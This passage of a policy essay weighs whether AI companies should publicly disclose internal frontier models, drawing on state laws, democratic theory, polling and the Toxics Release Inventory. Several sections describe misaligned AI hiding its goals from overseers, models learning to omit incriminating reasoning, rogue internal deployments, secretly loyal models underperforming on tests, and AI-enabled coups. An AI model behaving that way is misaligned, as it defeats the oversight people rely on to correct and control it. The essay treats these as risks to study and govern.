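|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework | Being a large developer | Everyone | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Public, with redactions | Binding, but the company writes and amends it |
| SB 53, release report | Making a model available to third parties | Everyone | At or before deployment | Public, with redactions | Binding |
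| SB 53, internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the company's own reasonable schedule | Confidential | Binding |
| SB 53, incident report | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if lives are in danger | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Confidential | Binding |
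| RAISE, internal-use summary | Same as SB 53 | New York's Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Confidential | Binding from January 2027 |
| SB 315, internal-use summary | Same as SB 53 | Illinois's emergency management agency | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Confidential | Binding from January 2027 |
| SB 315, audit | Yearly | Everyone | 30 days after the company receives it | Public, with redactions | Binding from January 2028 |
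| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Model with systemic risk | AI Office; summaries for everyone | Need for an update considered at least every six months | Full report confidential, summaries public | Companies choose whether to sign |
| White House accord, as reported | No public notice reported | None reported | None reported | Not specified in the reported terms | Voluntary |
| Anthropic, risk report | Regular schedule | Everyone | Every three to six months | Public, with redactions | Voluntary; can change at will |
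| Anthropic, extra analysis | Internal model judged significantly riskier on misalignment or automated research | Everyone | 30 days after that judgement | Public | Voluntary; can change at will |
| OpenAI, system card or similar report | Model launch | Everyone | At launch | Public | Part of its SB 53 framework, which it can amend |

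## Do citizens have a right to know?

State laws send most information about internal models to officials, and Anthropic can withdraw its promise to inform everyone else. If citizens have a claim to this information, it is therefore a moral claim, which legislators may or may not turn into law. The argument for it goes like this:

1. Some internal AI systems could do great harm to people everywhere, or give their owners great power.
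2. People should have a say in decisions that expose them to grave danger or shift a great deal of power.
3. They cannot have a say about a system if they do not know it exists.
4. So a company that has such a system owes them notice.

Ball and Kokotajlo argued in TIME that a company could conceivably build a world-changing system almost entirely in secret, with only AI companies and perhaps the top of the American government knowing about it. They called this a power imbalance "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". They also noted that every frontier company had said AI policy should come from democratic deliberation, and argued that this is impossible if the public has no idea what the companies are building.

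In September 2026, OpenAI accepted much of this. It wrote that AGI must be democratically governed and that this "can only happen through an informed public debate". It said people need to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the labs, not just hear news about particular risks and incidents. It also said that whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement must depend partly on informed democratic choices. OpenAI can hardly reject the principle after that, although it can still dispute how much the public needs to know.

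### Does being affected give people a say?

The idea that people should have a say in decisions that endanger them is a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it back to a maxim of Roman law and illustrate it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if every American approved, people in the countries with worse storms would have no democratic way to influence him. A company whose model could hack hospitals around the world is in a similar position, because it makes its decisions internally but much of the danger falls on people outside it.

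The political theorist Robert Dahl, whom many credit with the modern version of the principle, applied it only to governments and saw problems with it almost at once. It seemed to imply that Latin Americans should vote in US elections, and that people who pay more tax should have more influence. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, doubt the basic idea, asking why being affected by a decision should give anyone a right to take part in it. A new supermarket may ruin the grocer across the road, but few people think the grocer should get a vote on whether it opens.

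The philosopher Anna Stilz, whose criticisms Fung and Gray summarise, worries that giving outsiders influence can undermine a group's ability to govern itself. She also thinks corporations, like churches and universities, can legitimately run themselves without being democracies.

These are good objections to giving everyone a vote on what OpenAI trains, but they apply much less to notifying the public. If billions of foreigners could vote in American elections, each American's vote would count for far less. But a notice is no less useful to an American because a Brazilian also reads it. Fung and Gray also describe weaker uses of the principle, such as requiring decision makers to review how their choices affect other people. A duty to publish a short notice is closer to that than to a vote.

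Part of the argument does not depend on the all-affected principle. Someone who stores explosives beside a row of houses owes the neighbours a warning, even if they have no right to decide what he stores. This duty comes from the danger and not from any theory of democracy, so a critic of the principle can accept it. For AI, it applies only to dangerous models, which excludes most internal models.

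The duty to warn is a weaker reason to tell the public about models that automate research. A model that takes over a company's research may not endanger anyone directly, but it could give the company's leaders far more power than their rivals or their government. The case for notice then depends on the claim that citizens should have a say in large shifts of power, which is more controversial than the claim that someone who stores explosives should warn the neighbours.

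### What citizens need to know

Even if people should have a say, they don't have a right to every fact that interests them. In *On citizens' right to information*, Marciel (2023) distinguishes a broad right to whatever someone might find useful, such as details of German courses, from a narrower right that people have as citizens to what they need to make political decisions. News that AI is about to take over AI research affects what voters should want from schools, regulators and the armed forces, so it plausibly falls under the narrower right, unlike news that a new model is good at poetry.

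Marciel gives several grounds for the narrower right. Each citizen has an interest in understanding which policies to support, and in other voters being well informed, because everyone has to live with the outcome of the vote. Democracy may not last if people can't get reliable news. A vote hardly expresses a free choice if the voter had no fair chance to learn the facts. Citizens have a right only to that fair chance, so a notice that most people ignored could still satisfy it.

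However, Marciel places the main duties on journalists and the state, not on private companies. He does mention the legal scholar Mark Bovens, who argued that private bodies might have to disclose information that is crucial to citizens. Internal models are a good example, because journalists can't report what only a company knows. The public first heard of Mythos Preview through an accidental leak. If the state has a duty to keep citizens informed, the most direct way to fulfil it is to make the company publish the information.

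People can have some say over a system they have never heard of, but their say is much less useful than it would be if they knew about it. Legislators can write rules for a type of system before anyone builds one, as California did. But voters who haven't been told about a system can't tell whether the rules already apply to something or whether stricter ones are urgent. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that a badly informed public would pass harmful laws, or fail to act when it should. IT Brief UK quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explaining that the company published its policy ideas early because people are more likely to make a good decision when they have more time to debate ideas beforehand. That reasoning applies at least as well to news about a model.

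### Is it enough for officials to know?

Democracies keep many secrets, and citizens elect representatives partly to deal with matters that can't be public. On this view, a confidential report to the government satisfies the democratic argument.

At present, the reports don't necessarily reach anyone whom voters elected. California's confidential summaries, for example, go to an emergency office.

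Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project essay gives another reason for doubt. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off their money, so the representatives who might have said no never got to decide. Kokotajlo suspects that if an AI company let a president in on its project, the president would see a whistleblower as a traitor. This is speculation about motives, but it illustrates how a government can "know" about a project when the only officials who know are a few of the project's supporters.

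Some of the decisions are also political rather than technical. Kokotajlo asks, for example, whether an AI system should ever lie for the greater good, and whose side it should take if its developer and the government disagree. Engineers and security officials have no special authority to answer these questions for everyone else.

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that a handful of executives and officials are making such choices in private, and that both groups have financial and political reasons to favour speed. The industry's planned standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would not solve this. The companies say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but Austin points out that the stockbrokers' body works because a government agency oversees it, and the AI body would have no such overseer.

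Voters also need to judge how officials respond. If a governor receives a warning in March and ignores it, voters can't hold that against the governor in November unless they find out. They don't need the technical details for this, just as citizens can debate whether their country should have nuclear weapons without seeing the designs.

### Trade secrets and property

A company pays for its model and owns it, and owners don't normally have to tell strangers what they have. Even the minimal disclosure that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted from companies has some commercial value, since competitors can learn from it what is possible. But ownership doesn't usually include a right to endanger other people without telling them.

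OpenAI already accepts that secrecy has limits after a model has done harm. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company supports a legal duty to notify organisations in writing if a model under development gets past their security controls and into protected systems. This would require a company to reveal something about a model it had not released. A warning before the break-in would be at least as useful to an organisation such as a hospital, because it could still improve its defences.

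OpenAI promises to keep publishing, with an exception for proprietary information, but gives no rule for applying the exception. Without a limit, a company could cite trade secrets whenever a finding was embarrassing. A reasonable limit would let it withhold its training methods, test questions and research plans, but not the fact that a model had crossed a threshold.

### Which public?

If the duty comes from the American system of government, an American company owes notice to Americans. If it comes from exposing people to danger, the company owes notice to everyone it endangers, wherever they live. OpenAI seems to accept the wider duty. It writes that "people everywhere" need to understand where frontier AI is heading, and Lehane warns that failures could have consequences far beyond the country where a company develops a model.

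Which country's citizens have a right to know hardly matters for a notice on a public website, because people in Nairobi can read it as soon as people in San Francisco can. It matters a great deal for private briefings, because if a company tells only its home government, everyone else depends on the US or Chinese government to pass the warning on.

The choice also matters for what people can do with the information, since most of them can't vote in the company's home country. Laura Valentini, another contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, faced this problem as a foreigner in Britain during the Brexit referendum. She thinks she deserved some influence because she contributed to British society, not merely because the result affected her. By that test, a Kenyan farmer who has had nothing to do with the AI industry would have little claim to a say, but he would still have a strong claim to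 a warning, because an AI-designed pathogen could kill him as easily as it could kill a Californian.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose giving the public a say through a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. They also argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the labs engage them and set the thresholds they apply. The assembly could judge the pace of AI development only if the labs told it what their internal models could do.

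### Being told is not agreeing

A patient who learns about an operation afterwards has been informed but has not consented. Consent requires that the patient know beforehand and be able to refuse, and that the surgeon respect the refusal. A public notice only informs people, and often does so late. OpenAI, for instance, restarted its largest training run before it confirmed the finding about Astra.

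In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the public deserves disclosure closer to when a company notices a new capability, so that people have longer to prepare. This would help, but even an immediate notice comes after the company has trained the model. The public could still influence whether the company releases the model, how much it uses the model internally, and whether it trains a stronger successor.

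People also need a way to respond. Kokotajlo's proposal to invite public comments on safety cases would let people comment on decisions but not block them, and he accepts that the same small group would keep making them. If the company can ignore every comment and no legislature is willing to act, a notice may only announce a decision the company has already made. Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people having agency. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that trade. Altman would still be making it even if a notice told the public about it.

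The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* demands much more than public notice. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, to be lifted only after there is broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported its launch on October 22, 2025. It now has more than 71,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

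Under a duty of notice, a company may continue unless somebody stops it, whereas under the Statement it may not begin until the public agrees. The Statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a majority counts as "strong", or who would measure public support.

Ball and Kokotajlo agreed about notice but disagreed about the Statement, in an exchange Mowshowitz describes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Kokotajlo signed the Statement and called it basically common sense, though not a detailed policy. Ball thought it counterproductive because enforcing a worldwide ban might require a global body with almost unchecked power. He also doubted that existing research could continue if safety had to be proven first. Supporters replied that people can agree on a goal before they work out how to achieve it. The split shows that someone can favour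 notice without favouring a public veto. Ball has since joined OpenAI, where he was head of strategic futures when he published *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

Kokotajlo also recalled hearing colleagues at OpenAI say that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let the company build it. If a company decides what people learn about its models, their approval may reflect its marketing more than their own judgement. People therefore need to be told honestly about the models before they can consent, although telling them is far from enough to establish consent.

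### What polls show

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) says that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because someone who doesn't support the status quo may want something else or have no opinion.

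In its longer analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Many Americans seem to expect companies to go ahead whether or not the public agrees.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and found that they preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. Most of the policy questions made people choose between options and paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which discourages easy agreement. But the respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for how people who join such panels may differ from other voters. Both institutes also campaign on AI policy.

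Austin cites two other polls. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Someone who mainly objected to a data centre near their home could have supported that pause.

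These results show broad support for regulating AI, but they don't measure support for public notice. A person might want independent standards and be content for inspectors to keep their findings private. The polls also can't substitute for informed consent, because the respondents didn't know what the companies' best internal models could do.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The United States already has a right-to-know law for another industrial danger, toxic chemicals. After a 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed many people living nearby, Congress passed a law in 1986 that created the Toxics Release Inventory. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains that Congress wanted to give neighbours, consumers and environmental activists information they could use to pressure polluters.

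*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) describes the law, which required a manufacturing plant with at least ten full-time employees to report its toxic releases each year if it made or used more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The list grew from over 300 substances to over 600 by 1995. The Environmental Protection Agency put the reports in a public database. The law didn't make any plant reduce its releases, but reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people called the law a striking success.

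Bui doubted that disclosure caused most of the drop in toxic releases. She found that releases from oil refineries had fallen largely as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. Nobody had tracked toxic releases before 1987, so researchers couldn't compare plants before and after the law. Companies reported their own numbers, which contained many errors, and the public had no practical way to check the figures.

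Earlier researchers had found that share prices fell when companies' pollution figures came out. But the government released every company's figures on the same day, so an industry-wide fall in share prices that day could look like many separate reactions to pollution. After Bui corrected for this, the effect on oil companies was no longer statistically significant. She thought it most likely that disclosure had worked through state and local governments, which used the figures to introduce stricter rules.

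Other research is also mixed. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states spread the figures more widely, plants released fewer pounds of chemicals but the health risks barely changed, which is possible because some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others. In preliminary work, Bennear found no sign that releases of lead and mercury fell after the government required reports on smaller quantities of them. Bennear noted that most of the effect might have come when reporting first began, and that the figures could still help governments decide where to spend money.

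*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, is more critical of such laws in general. It argues that they largely fail to change behaviour unless they work through legal mechanisms, and that the information often reaches small groups of sophisticated users rather than affected communities. On this evidence, a notice about an AI model would probably do the most good if regulators or legislators had the power to act on it. But if people have a right to a warning, that right doesn't depend on whether the warning changes what the company does.

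The comparison with AI is far from exact. A plant can estimate its releases in pounds and compare them from year to year, but a company has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its next model may raise entirely different questions. People can find out which factories are near their homes, whereas a model could be used against someone on another continent. The inventory records past releases, while a threshold notice is about what a model might do.

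The 1986 law's emergency planning provisions are a closer match for that. Firefighters need to know in advance what could leak from a plant so they can plan their response. Most towns have no comparable plan for a dangerous AI model, and a notice would be of little use to them unless someone explained what to do.

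## Would public notice make AI development safer?

Public notice might be worth having for its effects, whether or not anyone has a right to it. In his essay on secret AGI for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo makes the fullest case that openness would make AI safer. He predicts that a company building AGI in secret would probably misjudge whether the system is safe, and that even if it judged correctly, its leaders might abuse the power they gained.

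### How secrecy could end in disaster

Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for some months while using it to build stronger successors. During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether they could trust the system. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on.

These decision makers would have a stake in the answer. Kokotajlo imagines them considering a way to retrain the system so that people could monitor its thoughts. Since retraining would take time and money and make the system less powerful, and the system seems to be behaving well, they would be tempted to skip it, and nobody outside the project would know they had the option.

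AI developers might not discover a mistake in time. SpaceX simulates its rockets in great detail and some still blow up, but its engineers can then find the fault and try again. An AI system with the wrong goals might try to stop people from noticing. Once such a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, a single undetected mistake could be catastrophic.

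If the system works as intended, the people who control it have extraordinary power. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, they fear being put on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they give up control, and they ask the AI how to avoid that.

He estimates that publicity would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research. This is plausible as a headcount, since if 40 people inside a company were doing the checking, the 10,000 outside researchers he wants to involve would be 250 times as many. But he assumes those researchers would have access to the models, so the estimate doesn't apply to a one-line announcement.

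The argument also fits a future project better than it fits AI companies in 2026. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, and OpenAI had outsiders test Astra before release. Kokotajlo worries that companies will restrict knowledge of their best systems to fewer people as security tightens and AI does more of the research.

### What outside reviewers have found

There is some evidence that outsiders catch mistakes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, since such pressure can teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been,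 and revised parts of its report.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It still agreed both times that the risk was low. In these cases, outside review has corrected the companies' reasoning but hasn't yet uncovered a danger they had missed.

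Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

A METR employee later described the limits of that exercise on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify every question in advance by its connection to misalignment, which left little room to discover problems it hadn't thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When METR could consult more people, they raised many new considerations. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that more minds would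 help, although METR has an interest in getting more access.

### What a bare notice adds

Suppose each reviewer has a probability *p* of spotting a serious flaw in a company's safety argument, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers spots it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each reviewer has a 2% chance of finding a flaw, 30 reviewers have about a 45% chance of finding it, and 300 have a chance of more than 99%. Real reviewers share blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. But a bare notice draws more people's attention without giving them a safety case, test results or a model to examine. Each person's chance of finding the flaw is then close to zero, so adding reviewers achieves almost nothing.

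Public notice that a model has crossed a threshold would tell journalists and legislators when to ask whether the required safeguards exist. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, told Transformer that she expected companies to break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI reached high risk levels within a few years, because they wouldn't have time to prepare the safeguards.

Public notice may not change how companies behave. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that transparency does not guarantee accountability, and discusses critics who fear "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information but change nothing else. It argues that public disclosure still makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, civil society and academics can use the information.

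Outsiders would need much more than a notice to properly scrutinize internal models. Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose about these models into four categories, each with different benefits and risks.

| Category | Examples | What outsiders could judge | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, differences from public models, share of computing power | How quickly internal AI is improving, and in which dangerous areas | Reveals research strategy; tests are costly |
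| Usage | Types of task, time without human steering, human review of changes | How much damage a failure could do | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, scores on misalignment tests | Whether the safeguards match the danger | Could help people or models evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how staff report incidents | How well the company controls its own people | Embarrassment; discourages companies from examining themselves |

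The main benefit of disclosing capabilities is that outsiders can see how fast AI is progressing inside the company. A sudden jump in scores on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, would suggest that the automation of AI research was advancing. The share of computing power that goes to internal models also matters, because a model can often do more with more computing power. If the company reveals that an internal model is a variant of one it already sells, outsiders can infer something about how the internal model was trained.

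However, the benchmarks behind these capability figures are hard to run reliably, and the best models may be close to saturating them. Publishing the figures can also reveal a new training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay before publishing some of these details.

If companies can't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, what safety measures it uses, and how much of the work on its training pipeline a human expert reviews. Only the first is about capabilities, and a bare notice that a model has crossed a threshold covers only part of it.

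They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because false claims would remain on record. That seems optimistic, since a false claim on record hurts a company only if someone later discovers that it was false.

### Making a secret seizure of power harder

A simple notice may do more to prevent abuses of power, because people don't need to understand a company's safety case to worry that its leaders have a capability nobody else has. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group could use AI to take over a country. The group might replace human workers with AI systems that obey only its members, build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the best abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy for itself.

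A notice would mainly help when one company has exclusive access to a capability. If a government knew that one company had far better hacking tools than anyone else, it could secure its military systems and demand oversight before anyone misused the tools. Without a notice, it might not know that it needed to do either.

The weakness of public notice is that the people who might seize power would also issue the notice. They could say nothing, or tell a model that was secretly loyal to them to underperform on tests. Once AI could do all the research, they could develop stronger models without involving other employees, so there might be no one left to blow the whistle. A notice is therefore most useful early, while many employees still know what the company's models can do and would recognise a false statement.

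Public notice might still stop less determined people from attempting a coup. Forethought thinks many potential coup leaders would act only if an easy chance came up. For the others, it recommends measures much stronger than disclosure, including giving auditors deep access, sharing the most powerful systems among several groups, and giving more people a say in decisions about AI development.

### Time to prepare

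A notice gains the time between its publication and when the public would otherwise have found out. Delaney and colleagues found a gap of about 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its official announcement, so a notice on the first day would have gained about 42 days. A notice 30 days later, the deadline Anthropic now sets itself for some internal models, would have gained only about 12. The gain could be much larger for a model that is never released, because the public might otherwise never find out about it.

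How useful that time is depends on who gets it. Even with six weeks' warning, a hospital can't fix flaws that nobody has told it about. Forethought recommends giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A warning helps most when it comes with that kind of help.

Six weeks makes little difference to an employer deciding whom to train over the next five years, but news that AI has taken over much of AI research could change its whole plan. Lawmakers can rarely pass a good law in six weeks, though they can hold hearings and start drafting one.

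The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* gives another reason to want a warning during internal use. It argues that if a misaligned AI takes over a company's research, it can shape the goals of its successors. A notice issued when the company releases a successor capable of taking over the world would probably come too late for anyone to intervene. The argument assumes that AI fully automates research and that the company doesn't detect the misalignment.

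### Fewer tests and safety work for show

A duty to announce bad results can discourage companies from looking for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed this problem for ordinary products. Consumers benefit when companies disclose the risks they know about, but companies learn more about their products' risks if they can stay silent about unfavourable findings.

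Requiring companies to publish test results can remove their financial incentive to test, as a simplified example shows. Suppose half of all products are safe, and buyers would pay $100 for a product they knew was safe and $60 for one they knew was risky. They would pay $80 for an untested one. A company that tests and must publish the result has an equal chance of getting $100 or $60, which averages $80, so testing gains it nothing.

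Now suppose companies can hide bad results. Two companies in six test their products, and one of them gets good news and announces it. Buyers can't distinguish the company with bad news from the four that never tested, so they pay all five the average value:

(4 × 80 + 60) / 5 = 76

A company that tests can expect either $100 or $76, an average of $88, while one that doesn't test gets $76. Any test that costs less than $12 is now worth running.

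AI companies can weaken a test without skipping it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways, such as making little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, and leaving out key results.

One remedy is to require notice whenever a company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. A company could then no longer avoid giving notice by skipping the test. It could still run a weak test and declare the model safe, so someone else would need to check the testing. Liability could also help. In Polinsky and Shavell's economic model, companies that must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, have no reason to hide the risks, and compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect.

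The AI Futures Project concedes that its plan to open nearly all AI research to the public might lead companies to avoid research that could make them look bad, such as measuring how often their models misbehave, and to practise "safety theater" instead. Charnock and colleagues have a similar worry about disclosing internal governance. They suggest that outside reviewers could keep some findings confidential, so that companies would be more willing to give them access.

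A bare notice creates less of this pressure because it reveals little. Adding a safety case and test results would make scrutiny possible, but it would also give the company more to hide. METR had to manage this tension in its cross-company review. It let companies withdraw without telling the public, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

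### Rushed releases and misdirected pressure

A company that has to reveal an internal model might release it sooner. Once the public knows about the model, the company gains less from keeping it in-house, and customers may start asking for it. If the company cut testing from six weeks to three, the notice could leave people less safe. A rule that applied only to unreleased models would strengthen the incentive to release early, because a company could avoid the rule by releasing the model.

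OpenAI waited almost four weeks after its first notice about Astra before releasing the model, which is mildly reassuring. But a company required to give notice might behave differently. Rules on testing before release would address the risk of rushed releases more directly than keeping the model secret.

Public pressure could also push policy in the wrong direction. People who hear about a dangerous model will naturally demand that the company not release it. The company could agree but keep using the model to automate its research, which *Beware delaying public deployment* considers the decisive stage. Alarmed politicians might instead merge all frontier AI work into a single government project. Forethought thinks this could reduce racing and improve security but would make a coup easier, because no rival project could check the central one for hidden loyalties.

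Secrecy doesn't prevent either mistake. Officials could make the same choices after a confidential briefing, with fewer people able to object, and the public may hear about the model anyway through a leak or an accident. A notice would better direct pressure at the right stage if it included how the company was using the model internally as well as what the model could do.

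## Would a notice help attackers or speed up rivals?

Criminals, foreign intelligence services and competing AI companies can read a public notice too, and some of them might use it to choose a target or decide to work faster because of it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness. His categories can therefore help sort the contents of a notice, but they can't settle whether a company should publish one.

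Three of his categories fit:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and a demonstration that something is possible can be enough to make others try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. People who want to do harm have countless methods to choose from, and a loud debate about defending against viruses may suggest to them that viruses are worth trying.

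### What each part of a notice could give away

| Content | Main hazard | What an attacker or rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a model crossed a threshold | Idea and attention | That the result is achievable, and which company has a model worth stealing |
| The domain, such as hacking or biology | Attention | Which kind of attack AI is getting better at |
| Test scores | Attention | How big the lead is, and which skills improved most |
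| Example results | Data, if the example still works | A usable flaw or procedure |
| Training methods | Data and idea | How to build a similar model |
| Security arrangements | Data | Where to break in |

Attackers outside the company can't use an internal model unless they steal it, which limits what they gain from knowing its domain or scores. They might seek the same capability from a public model, but they would have to get past its safeguards. In cybersecurity, a notice would add little to what attackers already know, because Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in detail in April 2026. Notices about biology need more care, because there is no quick equivalent of a software patch for biological threats.

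*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) sorts the facts a company could share even earlier, before a large training run begins. It starts from a promise sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to be open about how they manage risks, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

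On security, Belfield suggests that a company tell the public whether its protections meet its commitments and tell the government what those protections are. Whether to publish the location of the computing cluster is less clear. Publishing it might invite a cyberattack, but satellite images can often show a site's power supply, and the largest clusters are becoming hard to hide.

Belfield also considers how capable the company expects the model to be and whether it expects the model to approach a risk threshold, which is the item closest to a threshold notice. The objection is that competitors could use this information to estimate the model's performance and the company's costs.

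### When the fact itself is the hazard

A company can leave its methods and security arrangements out of a notice, but not the fact that a model crossed a threshold. The hardest case is therefore one in which that fact alone would help attackers or speed up rivals.

Suppose a rival could spend $5 billion on a project that would bring in $10 billion if a certain capability is achievable and nothing if it isn't. If the rival thinks the chance is 40%, it expects to get back $4 billion and doesn't start. Then a competitor announces that it has the capability. The rival now puts the chance at 90%, expects $9 billion and goes ahead. A rival that had already put the chance at 80% would have started without the notice. In this example, the bare fact that the capability exists changes what a rival does only if the rival had serious doubts.

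The first notice about a capability therefore reveals the most. By August 2026, Anthropic had already shown that a model could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself, so OpenAI's competitors didn't need a notice about Astra to learn that. They would learn much more from the news that a company had unexpectedly automated all of its research.

Spies already have good reason to steal from every leading AI company, but a notice could help them choose which one to attack first and when. The danger is greatest if the company publishes the notice before it has secured the model. OpenAI was still tightening its security when it announced its suspicions about Astra. Delaying the notice briefly could reduce this risk.

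In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed letting companies report anonymously through a government institute. This would make it harder for a thief to work out which company to target, but only somewhat, because few companies could plausibly have built such a model. It would not reduce racing, since rivals would still learn that someone had succeeded.

### The atomic bomb

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo compares secret AI development to the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did.

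The record supports him. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says a British report concluding that a bomb was possible reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in October 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviets a sketch of it showing its components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Meanwhile, Congress approved $800 million for the project in 1944 under the heading "expediting production". Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that only seven or eight members knew what the money was for.

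American officials didn't realise that spies had obtained secrets about the atom bomb. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an internal history from 1944 in which they credited their investigators with preventing any substantial leak. An AI company could likewise fail to realise that secrets about its model had leaked.

But knowing about the bomb did not make Soviet leaders hurry. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste its resources. The country was also fighting for survival. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, and in May its leaders asked for only about 400 more at the main laboratory. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August, Stalin began a crash programme and told its scientific director, "Ask for whatever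 you like." By 1951, the programme involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

This is a problem for Kokotajlo's argument, because a rival government can have excellent intelligence and still not develop AI as fast as it can until something public convinces its sceptical leaders. A notice from an American AI company might convince them by confirming what their spies had been reporting.

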